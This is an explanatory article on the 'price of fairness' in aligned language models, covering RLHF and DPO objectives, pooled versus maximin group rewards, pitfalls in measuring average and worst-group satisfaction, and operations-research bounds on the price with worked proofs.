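# The price of fairness in aligned language models: what average satisfaction is lost when training serves the worst-off group

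## Average satisfaction, worst-group satisfaction and how models are trained for each

The price of fairness in a language model is the average user satisfaction lost when developers train the model for the group it serves worst. This loss can arise in preference training, where developers adjust a model using people's choices between its responses. Those choices often differ by age, nationality, profession or taste. Training a model to please users on average can therefore leave one group badly served, and training it to serve that group better may make it less satisfying to the others.

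*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote text in the style of IMDb film reviews. A majority group supplied 80 percent of the preference data and wanted positive text of any length, while a minority supplied the other 20 percent and wanted short text of any mood. Both groups were artificial. A sentiment classifier chose the more positive text in each pair for the majority, and the shorter text was always chosen for the minority. A review can be both short and positive, but praise takes words, so the two preferences can compete when one model has to write for both groups.

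### From pairwise choices to a trained model

Training treats a language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. Developers first teach the raw model to follow instructions by showing it good responses. The result serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then collect human choices between responses, fit a reward model to those choices, and optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF once made up nearly all of this late stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports that developers now use it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In Lambert's account, preference training mostly handles style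 and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and groups of users are likely to disagree about these.

The training data is a large set of pairwise choices. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say this format is used because people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can write rules for it.

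To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, a person is equally likely to choose either. If one response's reward is higher by one unit, the person chooses it 73 percent of the time. This rises to 95 percent for three units and 99.8 percent for six, so once a preference is strong, making it stronger hardly changes the choices. The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the choices. The zero point of a person's reward scale therefore cannot be determined from comparisons,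 however many there are.

The reward model is a second network, often a copy of the reference model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it so that its rewards make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

Then comes the policy. Write $R(\pi)$ for the expected reward of a policy, averaged over prompts and over the responses it gives. Developers look for the policy that solves

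$$\max_{\pi}\; R(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which helps keep the new policy close to the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new policy favors responses that the reference model would rarely have given. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

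The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. A weak penalty therefore turns small differences in reward, including those caused by mistakes in the reward, into very large differences in behavior.

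Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a language model without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore use the log-ratio term as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the choices.

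### The average and the minimum

The procedure so far does not specify whose preferences the reward $r$ represents. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) acknowledges that InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, was fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's own labelers and researchers, rather than to broader human values.

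Suppose instead that developers know which group each annotator belongs to. They can then estimate a group reward $r_g$ for each group $g$, a number for how much its members like a response. Let $R_g(\pi)$ be that group's expected reward under a policy, and let $w_g$ be the group's weight, with the weights summing to one. The two objectives are

$$\text{average:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \sum_g w_g R_g(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

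$$\text{maximin:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; \min_g R_g(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The argument for maximizing the average is that a gain counts the same whoever receives it. But the average can be high even when the value for one party is very low, as Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. The argument for maximizing the minimum is an egalitarian rule that Chakraborty and colleagues take from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. The rule is that society should raise the utility of whoever has least.

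The utilitarian optimum is the available policy with the highest average satisfaction, and the maximin policy is the one with the highest worst-group satisfaction. Which policies are available depends on how far training may move the model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes this limit explicit by replacing the penalty on KL divergence from the reference model with a cap, so a policy is available if its divergence stays below a fixed number.

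Invented rewards for the film reviews show how the two objectives can part. The table leaves the KL penalty aside.

| Review | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average by population share (80/20) | Average with groups equal | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long rave | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Two warm sentences | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| Three flat words | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.0 |

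If people count equally, the utilitarian optimum is to always write the long rave. The maximin policy always writes the two warm sentences, because no mixture of the three responses does better for the worse-served group, and average satisfaction falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If the two groups count equally regardless of size, the warm sentences also have the highest average, so serving the worst-off group does not lower it. The loss therefore depends on the weights. Zhong and colleagues weight their parties equally and call that a normative choice. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weight users equally, arguing that any other weighting counts some people more than others and needs a strong justification.

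People who build methods that train for the worst-off group have long worried about losing average satisfaction. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) propose training to minimize the worst group's loss, so that imbalances in the data do not leave any group far behind, but they concede that this approach may be too conservative and may degrade average performance. The price of fairness measures the loss in average satisfaction as a share of the average satisfaction that the utilitarian optimum achieves.

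Shirali and colleagues have a more basic objection to the minimum, which is that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't set a zero for each group's rewards. Adding one to every minority reward in the table changes neither anyone's choices nor the ranking by average. But the long rave now gives both groups 1.0, while the warm sentences still give the majority only 0.6, so the maximin policy switches to the rave. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the group rewards (plus a constant) avoid depending on these zeros, which cannot be determined from the data. The objection applies whenever rewards come from choices alone. It mostly goes away if annotators rate responses on a scale that means the same thing in every group, or if developers choose each group's zero themselves, for instance by setting it at the reward of the reference model. A maximin result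 therefore always depends on an assumption about how to compare groups.

### What a pooled reward model maximizes

Ordinary RLHF does not keep a separate reward for each group. Developers pool all annotators' choices and fit one reward model to them. Pooling amounts to a third objective, distinct from average and worst-group satisfaction, and it need not maximize the average even with unlimited data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as that of a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everybody's choices at once.

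Pooling causes trouble because it averages the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how much data each group supplied, before inferring a reward. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens for strong preferences, so a group that cares intensely shifts the average little more than a group that cares moderately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the pooled model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. Here it is the probability that a random annotator picks the response over a random alternative.

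Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. Mentioning the grant gives higher average utility, yet the pooled model scores it lower because most customers prefer responses that omit it. A chatbot trained on those scores leaves the grant out, which lowers average utility and fails the students who need the information.

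Pooling can also err toward compromise. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users give a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third swap the rewards for long and short, and the last third give the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33 and the medium one averages 1, but users choose the medium one over either alternative about 50.3 percent of the time. The pooled model, or DPO on the same data, therefore ranks it first. The medium summary also happens to be the maximin choice, so it is hard to describe pooling as simply majority rule.

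The outcome also depends on which responses developers show to annotators. In another of these constructed examples, raising one response's share of the comparison candidates from 2 to 4 percent reverses the pooled ranking of the other two, although no one's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from a Pew Research Center survey question that asked 5,101 people about buying an electric car. Borda count and average reward ranked different answers first. This example shows that the mismatch can occur with real opinions, but not how often it occurs in chat, because the answers are survey options and the rewards rest on an assumed model of choice.

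Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling gives the same order as the average when individual departures from the average reward follow the same well-behaved random pattern for every response. The two also agree in the film-review table, where the long rave comes first by both Borda count and population share. But nobody can verify the agreement from anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that if half of all choices go each way, the population may be indifferent, or it may consist of two equal camps with strong, opposing preferences. Zhong and colleagues give a small example of the second case. One half of the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. From pooled comparisons the three responses look tied, but group labels would show that B is the only one that gives neither half a reward of 0. Even without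 labels, Halpern and colleagues report, two comparisons from each annotator instead of one can be enough to recover the mix of preferences under certain structural assumptions.

Gölz and colleagues use the term "distortion" for the loss in average utility from learning on comparisons. They define it as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility. This loss arises from incomplete information about people's utilities, whereas the price of fairness comes from choosing a different objective and can remain even when developers know every group's reward exactly. An experiment that compares a maximin policy with an ordinary RLHF model mixes the two losses, because the RLHF model may itself fall below the utilitarian optimum. The comparison can then understate the price of fairness, or even make the maximin policy appear to raise average utility.

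## How the price is calculated from rewards and win rates

Write $A(\pi)$ for the average satisfaction that a policy achieves and $W(\pi)$ for the satisfaction of the group it serves worst. If $\pi_{\mathrm{util}}$ is the utilitarian optimum and $\pi_{\mathrm{fair}}$ is the fair policy, usually the maximin policy, then

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{A(\pi_{\mathrm{util}})-A(\pi_{\mathrm{fair}})}{A(\pi_{\mathrm{util}})}.$$

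In the film-review example, with people counted equally, the average falls from 0.80 to 0.60, so the price is 25 percent.

That figure describes one fair policy in one setting, but theorists often use "price of fairness" to mean a worst case. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) study a lender who picks applicants from two groups, and they define the price as the largest share of utility that can be lost to fairness in any instance of the problem. Operations researchers have proved bounds on such worst cases, but the price for a particular language model can be far below them. Utility in Jabbari and Wang's model is also the lender's profit, whereas here it is the groups' satisfaction.

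The price leaves out what the worst-off group received in return. A second measure puts that in the denominator:

$$\text{loss per point gained} = \frac{A(\pi_{\mathrm{util}})-A(\pi_{\mathrm{fair}})}{W(\pi_{\mathrm{fair}})-W(\pi_{\mathrm{util}})}.$$

For the film reviews, the majority makes up 80 percent of people and loses 0.4 points, which lowers average satisfaction by 0.32. The minority makes up the other 20 percent and gains 0.6, which raises the average by 0.12. The average therefore falls by 0.20. The price is 0.20 divided by 0.60, or a third of a point of average satisfaction for each point the minority gains.

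Published scores show how far the two measures can diverge. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained small language models to predict how different groups answer survey questions, either by ranking the possible answers as a group would or by predicting what share of the group picks each one. Scores run from 0 to 1, and every group counts equally in the average. One training run used the mean of the groups' scores as the reward, and another used the lowest group's score. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores, treating the run trained on the mean as the utilitarian optimum.

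| Model, groups and task | Trained on the mean: average / worst group | Trained on the lowest: average / worst group | Price | Loss per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, countries, ranking | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 14.3% | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, US groups, ranking | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 8.6% | 1.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, US groups, ranking | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 3.5% | 6.0 |
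| Qwen3-0.6B, countries, answer shares | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | −11.6% | none: the average rose |

A low price of fairness can mean that the fair policy did very little. On the US groups, Gemma's price is less than half of Llama's. But Gemma loses more than three times as much average satisfaction as Llama for each point its worst group gains, because that group gained only 0.003.

### Where the scale has its zero

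If average satisfaction falls from 0.60 to 0.57, the price of fairness is 5 percent. Adding 2 to every reward makes the average fall from 2.60 to 2.57, a price of 1.2 percent, although neither the policies nor the annotators' choices have changed. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so collecting more of them can't settle which figure is right.

The zero point of the reward scale can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. An evaluator could subtract 1 from all rewards on half the prompts without contradicting any recorded choice. The averages would then fall from 0.60 and 0.57 to 0.10 and 0.07, and the price of fairness would be 30 percent.

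The formula breaks down when average reward is negative. In one experiment, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares two methods of training for the worst-off group on a chat dataset, with a minority of 1 percent. Weighted by population, average reward is about −0.12 under one method and −0.33 under the other. Neither policy is a utilitarian optimum, but if the better one is used as the baseline, the formula gives a price of about −175 percent, which makes a large loss look like a large gain. Even with the true rewards available for training, the minority's mean score in that experiment is 0.032 with an error margin of 0.038, so its sign is uncertain and a percentage of it would be meaningless.

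The choice of metric also changes where zero is, and so changes the percentage loss. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) scores predicted answer shares by their Wasserstein distance from the group's, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of shares into the other. Many of its average distances are near 0.05, and a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 makes the distance 20 percent worse. *APPA* uses one minus the distance as its score, so the same change is a fall from 0.95 to 0.94, or 1.1 percent.

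*APPA* also rescales cosine similarity, another measure of agreement, from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1. Answer shares are never negative, so their cosine similarity is at least 0 and the rescaled score is at least 0.5. Every policy's score includes that 0.5, which makes any percentage loss look smaller.

The percentage loss in a win rate depends on whether the win rate is measured from zero or from 50 percent. If a win rate falls from 57.8 to 57.5 percent, the model has lost 0.5 percent of its wins. But a model no better than the fixed baseline would win about 50 percent of comparisons, so only the margin above 50 reflects an improvement. That margin falls from 7.8 to 7.5 points, a loss of 3.8 percent. Either figure is defensible if researchers state which one they are reporting.

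One remedy is to divide the loss by the improvement from training, $A(\pi_{\mathrm{util}})-A(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the reference model's average was 0.45, a fall from 0.60 to 0.57 gives up 20 percent of the improvement, whatever constant an evaluator adds to all rewards. However, this share becomes huge when training improved the model only slightly. A second remedy is to use the loss per point gained, which is also unaffected by adding a constant to every group's rewards or changing the units for all groups together. Neither remedy helps if a point of reward means more in one group than in another, or if each group has its own arbitrary zero, because then it is uncertain which group is worst off.

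### How much each group counts

In a population with a 90 percent majority and a 10 percent minority, suppose one policy gives the two groups rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and a fairer policy gives them 0.6 and 0.5. Switching to the fairer policy lowers the population-weighted average from 0.74 to 0.59, a loss of about 20 percent. If the groups are weighted equally, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.55, a gain of 10 percent. The two policies have the same average when the majority's weight is 60 percent, because its weighted loss (0.6 × 0.2) then equals the minority's weighted gain (0.4 × 0.3).

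The baseline policy also depends on the weights. If these two policies were the only ones available, the first would be the utilitarian optimum under population weights and the second would be the optimum under equal weights. The price of the fairer policy would then be zero under equal weights. Reporting a price of −10 percent would be wrong, because the baseline in the formula is the best policy under the same weights used for the average.

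In an experiment on school mathematics problems in *SharedRep-RLHF*, the choice of weights nearly doubles the percentage loss in the average score. The majority mostly wanted short answers, and a minority of 20 percent mostly wanted step-by-step Socratic ones. One trained model gave the majority a mean score of 0.599 and the minority 0.270, while another gave them 0.522 and 0.296. Moving from the first model to the second lowers the population-weighted average by 10.6 percent and the equal-weighted average by 5.9 percent. Neither figure is a price of fairness, because both models came from methods that train for the worst-off group.

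Studies differ in how they weight groups when computing the average. Jabbari and Wang weight groups by population share. Srewa and colleagues weight them equally, so Nigeria counts as much as the United States. Ramesh and colleagues leave the weights as an input in a version of their method that combines the average loss with the worst group's loss. A group's share of the annotations is a poor basis for the weights, because it may reflect whom the developers managed to recruit rather than who uses the model. When a study publishes each group's score, readers can apply whatever weights they think right.

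### Which policy serves as the baseline

No available policy has higher average satisfaction than the utilitarian optimum, so a correctly calculated price of fairness is never negative. Published comparisons can still give negative numbers because they often use a different baseline.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compares a pooled reward model with a method that learns different patterns of preference separately. In a controlled test, the second method raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-aligned groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. The formula gives a price of −45 percent. The price can be negative because a pooled model can fall short of the best average, and correcting its errors can help both the average and the worst-off group.

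Invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Let the utilitarian optimum have an average of 0.80, the pooled model 0.70 and the maximin policy 0.72. The price is 10 percent. Measured against the pooled model it appears to be −3 percent, because

$$\underbrace{0.70-0.72}_{\text{measured loss}} = \underbrace{(0.80-0.72)}_{\text{cost of fairness}} - \underbrace{(0.80-0.70)}_{\text{cost of pooling}}.$$

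A policy trained on the properly weighted average of the group rewards would have achieved higher average satisfaction than either policy compared. The measured loss leaves out this difference, so a developer who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that fairness did not reduce average satisfaction.

A run that trains on the right average can still miss the optimum. In *APPA*, the Qwen model's average score was 0.730 before reinforcement learning and 0.726 after training on the groups' mean score. The price of fairness measured against that run is negative because the training failed to raise the average, not because fairness improved it.

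Llama's 14.3 percent on the country rankings is just as doubtful. A third run, which gave more weight to groups that had scored poorly so far, had an average of 0.536 and a worst-group score of 0.487, both higher than in either of the other runs. The price of fairness among these three policies is therefore zero, and the 14.3 percent is only the drop in the average from one unsuccessful way of training on the minimum.

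The way such a run applies the minimum may be partly to blame. In their 2025 evaluation, Srewa and colleagues take the lowest group score separately for each question, whereas the maximin policy maximizes the lowest group average over all questions. Suppose one model scores 1 with the first group and 0 with the second on one question, and the reverse on another, so both groups average 0.5. A model that scores 0.3 with both groups on both questions ranks higher under the question-by-question rule, because its lowest score on each question is 0.3 rather than 0, even though both groups' averages fall to 0.3.

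The KL penalty can produce a negative price even when training works perfectly. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half the time. One group always gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0 from the first response and 0.8 from the second. With equal group weights and $\beta = 0.4$, training on the average raises the second response's probability to 73 percent. Training on the minimum raises it to 88 percent, because the worse-off group's reward counts in full instead of at half weight. The maximin policy has the higher average satisfaction, 0.85 compared with 0.79, because it moves further from the reference model. Comparing policies with the same limit on KL divergence, instead of the same penalty coefficient, removes this discrepancy.

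The two policies being compared must also have the same information about the user. Brodkey and colleagues use the best fixed mix of responses as their benchmark and note that a policy given the user's group can beat it. If the fair policy had this information and the average-trained policy did not, comparing them would wrongly attribute to fairness a gain that comes from the extra information.

Finally, the sign of the price varies between papers. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the price as the percentage change in reward compared with an ordinary training run, so a positive price means an improvement. Its prices became more negative as fairness increased, and both groups of agents lost reward. This can happen when training penalizes differences between groups, because making the better-off group worse off reduces the penalty. An exact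 maximin policy could not leave every group worse off than under the utilitarian optimum, because that would lower the minimum.

### Noise in small groups and small tests

If ten groups all have a true win rate of 60 percent, the true worst-group win rate is also 60 percent. A test with 100 comparisons per group will nearly always give a lower figure, because it picks out whichever group scored lowest by chance. Each group's measured rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/100}$, or about 4.9 percentage points, and the lowest of ten such measurements averages about 52.5 percent.

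In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied this problem for measures of how unevenly a model performs across groups. They simulated tests with 5,000 people split evenly among 5 to 150 groups, running each setting 1,000 times. Every measure they tried overstated the true differences, including the gap between the best and worst groups, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, did not fix this. In a simulation with 100 groups that all performed equally well, the ordinary 95 percent bootstrap interval for the variance between groups never contained the true value. Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the part due to sampling, but this correction does not work for the minimum.

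The bias affects the price of fairness mostly through the average loss per point gained by the worst-off group. Suppose that under the utilitarian optimum nine groups have win rates of 65 percent and one has 45, and that under the maximin policy all ten have 60. The average falls by 3 points and the worst-off group gains 15, so the true ratio is 0.2. With 100 comparisons per group, the measured minimum is almost unbiased under the utilitarian optimum, because one group is clearly the lowest, but it is about 52.5 percent under the maximin policy. The gain then appears to be 7.5 points and the ratio 0.4. The test understates the worst-off group's gain more when a policy makes the groups' win rates more equal. Evaluators can avoid this by using half the data to identify the worst-off group and the other half to measure its satisfaction, although they may then pick the wrong group and slightly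 overestimate the minimum.

The price itself depends on averages, which are less biased but can still be too noisy to use. In the earlier example, where the win rate falls from 57.8 to 57.5 percent, 500 independent comparisons per policy give the difference a standard error of 3.1 points, about ten times the difference itself. Evaluators would need about 217,000 comparisons per policy to reduce the standard error to half the difference. Testing both policies on the same prompts lowers that number, because easy and hard prompts then affect both alike. A small test that finds no significant loss is weak evidence that the price is zero.

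Rounding also makes the price of fairness uncertain. The 2025 evaluation by Srewa and colleagues gives scores to two decimals, so when it reports a fall from 0.90 to 0.89, the true fall could be between almost 0 and almost 0.02, a price between 0 and 2.2 percent. *APPA* gives three decimals but no error margins. Llama's loss of 5.4 points for each point the worst-off group gained on the country rankings is calculated from a gain of 0.014. The ratio would be about 11 if the true gain were 0.007, and about 2.7 if it were 0.028.

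### What a study must report

- The satisfaction of each group under both policies, on the same prompts and with enough decimals to show small differences.
- The weight of each group in the average, along with its share of users and of the training data.
- The zero and the units of the reward scale, and the reference model's score on it. For win rates, the fixed baseline that the models compete against.
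- The results of a policy trained on the weighted average of the same group rewards, with the same information about users and a similar KL divergence from the reference model.
- The number of comparisons per group, and error margins that cover repeated training runs as well as the test sample.

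## What operations research proved about the size of the price

The concept of the price of fairness predates language models. Two teams developed it independently around 2009 while studying how to divide scarce resources among people who value them differently.

*The efficiency of fair division* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2009) studies how much total utility people lose when a split must be fair. In its basic model, the goods form a cake that can be cut anywhere, and each player values the whole cake at 1. An allocation is proportional if each of $n$ players gets at least $1/n$ by their own valuation, and equitable if all players get the same utility. The paper defines the price of fairness as the highest possible total utility divided by the highest total that a fair allocation can reach, so a price of 1.25 means a 20 percent loss of total utility.

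In one example, a cake has two parts. The first player wants only part A, while the second values A at 0.73 and B at 0.27. The total is highest, at 1.27, when the first player takes all of A and the second takes B, but the second player then falls far short of the one half that proportionality requires. Reaching one half takes about 32 percent of A, which takes 0.32 from the first player and gives the second only 0.23. The total falls to 1.18, a loss of 6.7 percent, which is the largest loss proportionality can cause with two players. Equitability can reduce the total for two players by up to 11.1 percent.

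In *The Price of Fairness* (2011), Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis proved limits on this price that apply to many problems besides dividing a cake. They were motivated by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to reassign take-off and landing slots when bad weather disrupts the schedule. Delays cost US airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had published many methods for minimizing the total cost, but hardly any were used. Fairness was apparently the reason, since some airlines would have been worse off than under the existing system. Network operators face the same problem when they allocate bandwidth, because the allocation that carries the most data may shut some users out.

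### The assumptions and the two fairness rules

The theorems concern a decision maker who knows every player's utility and has full control over the allocation. A player can be an airline, a stream of data or a group of users. Each allocation gives every player a nonnegative utility, and the utility set contains every list of utilities that some allocation can achieve. In the film-review example, the long rave gives the two groups utilities of (1, 0), the three flat words give (0, 1) and the two warm sentences give (0.6, 0.6).

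Bertsimas and colleagues first assume that the utility set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable lists is also achievable. Choosing between allocations at random ensures this if utility means expected utility. For example, a model that writes the long rave half the time and the warm sentences the other half gives the groups expected utilities of (0.8, 0.3). They also assume that the set is compact, which here means that utilities are bounded and the set includes its own boundary, so a best allocation exists. Their simplest results also assume that all players have the same maximum utility, which is what a player would get if the decision maker cared about nobody else.

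Under their definition of max-min fairness, the decision maker first divides each player's utility by that player's maximum. The decision maker then raises the lowest of these fractions as far as possible, then the second lowest as far as possible without reducing the lowest, and so on. When all maxima are equal, raising the lowest fraction is the same as finding a maximin policy, and the later steps choose among the policies that tie.

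An allocation is proportionally fair if switching to any other allocation would give the players percentage gains and losses that sum to zero or less. On a convex utility set, this is the allocation with the highest product of utilities. Proportional fairness protects players who have little, because a small absolute loss is a large percentage of what they have, but one player can still fall behind if the others gain enough.

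Proportional fairness extends John Nash's (1950) solution to two-person bargaining, and max-min fairness extends that of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975). The two solutions share three requirements: waste nothing, treat the players symmetrically, and ignore the units and zero points of their utility scales. Nash also requires that removing unchosen options not change the outcome. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead require that a player not lose when their own opportunities improve and the other player's maximum stays the same. No rule meets all five requirements, so there is no purely logical reason to prefer either solution.

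### The bounds for players with equal maximum utilities

For $n$ players and any utility set that meets the assumptions, Bertsimas and colleagues proved that

$$\text{price of max-min fairness} \le 1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}, \qquad \text{price of proportional fairness} \le 1-\frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n}.$$

The max-min bound is tight for every $n$, meaning that some utility set loses that much. The proportional bound is tight only when $\sqrt{n}$ is a whole number, because in its worst case the utilitarian solution serves exactly $\sqrt{n}$ players in full and the others not at all. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) gives the exact worst case for other values of $n$. The table gives all three limits. Its values for ten and twenty players, and most of its last column, are calculated from the formulas.

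| Players | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| 20 | 81.9% | 60.3% | 60.0% |

Caragiannis and colleagues also found 6.7 percent for two players dividing a cake, and their two-part cake reaches that figure under both definitions of fairness.

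These percentages are ceilings, and the price in an actual problem can be anywhere from zero up to the ceiling. For example, if twenty groups all like the same policy best, the price is zero. The ceiling rises with $n$ because more players make worse arrangements possible, but adding a player to a real problem need not raise its price.

A small communication network reaches the three-player ceiling. It has two links in a row, each able to carry one unit of data. The first flow uses only the first link, the second uses only the second link, and the third needs both. Each flow's utility is its transmission rate, which could reach 1 if the others stopped.

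| Rule | First flow | Second flow | Long flow | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 16.7% |
| Max-min fairness | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 25% |

Every unit of bandwidth that the long flow receives takes a unit away from each of the short flows. Max-min fairness gives all three the same rate regardless. Proportional fairness gives the long flow one third, because moving from there to the allocation with the highest total would give each short flow 50 percent more and the long flow 100 percent less, and these changes sum to zero. The network is a natural example, and Bertsimas and colleagues extend it to $k$ links with $k$ short flows and $k-1$ long ones. The extended network reaches the upper bound on the price of max-min fairness at every size.

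### Why max-min fairness cannot cost more than the bound

To compare the fair total with the highest total, the proof rescales utilities so that every player's maximum is 1 and uses $\varphi$, the highest utility that all players can have at the same time. This number is at least $1/n$, because the decision maker could pick one player at random and serve only that player. The max-min allocation gives everyone at least $\varphi$, so its total is at least $n\varphi$.

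The next step is to limit the highest total. The point where everyone has exactly $\varphi$ lies on the boundary of the utility set. (The proof lets players discard utility, which is harmless because none of the rules would ever choose to waste it.) At any boundary point of a convex set there is a supporting hyperplane, a flat surface that touches the set at that point and has the whole set on one side. With two players it is a straight line. In algebra, there are weights $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$, none negative and summing to 1, such that every achievable list of utilities satisfies

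$$\gamma_1u_1+\dots+\gamma_nu_n \le \varphi.$$

The inequality limits the weighted sum of the players' utilities to at most $\varphi$, where $\gamma_j$ is the weight on player $j$'s utility. Any one player can be given the full utility of 1, so $\gamma_j\le\varphi$ for every $j$.

Now consider how far an achievable list falls short of giving everyone 1. Because the weights sum to 1, the budget inequality is equivalent to $\sum_j\gamma_j(1-u_j)\ge 1-\varphi$. Replacing each $\gamma_j$ by $\varphi$, which is at least as large, gives

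$$\varphi\sum_j(1-u_j)\ge 1-\varphi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_j u_j\le n+1-\frac{1}{\varphi}.$$

Bertsimas and colleagues reach this limit by a longer route, treating the utilitarian solution as a knapsack problem in which the decision maker spends the budget on the cheapest players first. Either way, the fair total is at least this fraction of the highest total:

$$\frac{n\varphi}{n+1-1/\varphi}.$$

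The last step is to find the $\varphi$ that minimizes the fraction. Calculus gives $\varphi=2/(n+1)$, where the fraction equals $4n/(n+1)^2$. Subtracting this minimum from 1 gives the bound.

With two players, the worst value of $\varphi$ is 2/3. It occurs, for example, when serving player 2 takes twice the resources of serving player 1, so that $u_1/2+u_2\le1$, and neither utility can exceed 1. The utilitarian solution gives player 1 a utility of 1 and player 2 a utility of 1/2, for a total of 3/2. Max-min fairness gives each player 2/3, for a total of 4/3, which is one ninth less than the utilitarian total.

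Fairness doesn't lower the total at either extreme of $\varphi$. If $\varphi=1$, all players can have their maximum at once. If $\varphi=1/n$, the players' interests are as opposed as the assumptions permit, but the highest possible total is only 1, and the fair allocation reaches it. So when players count equally and have the same maximum, strong competition alone doesn't cause a loss. The loss arises because some players take more resources to serve than others.

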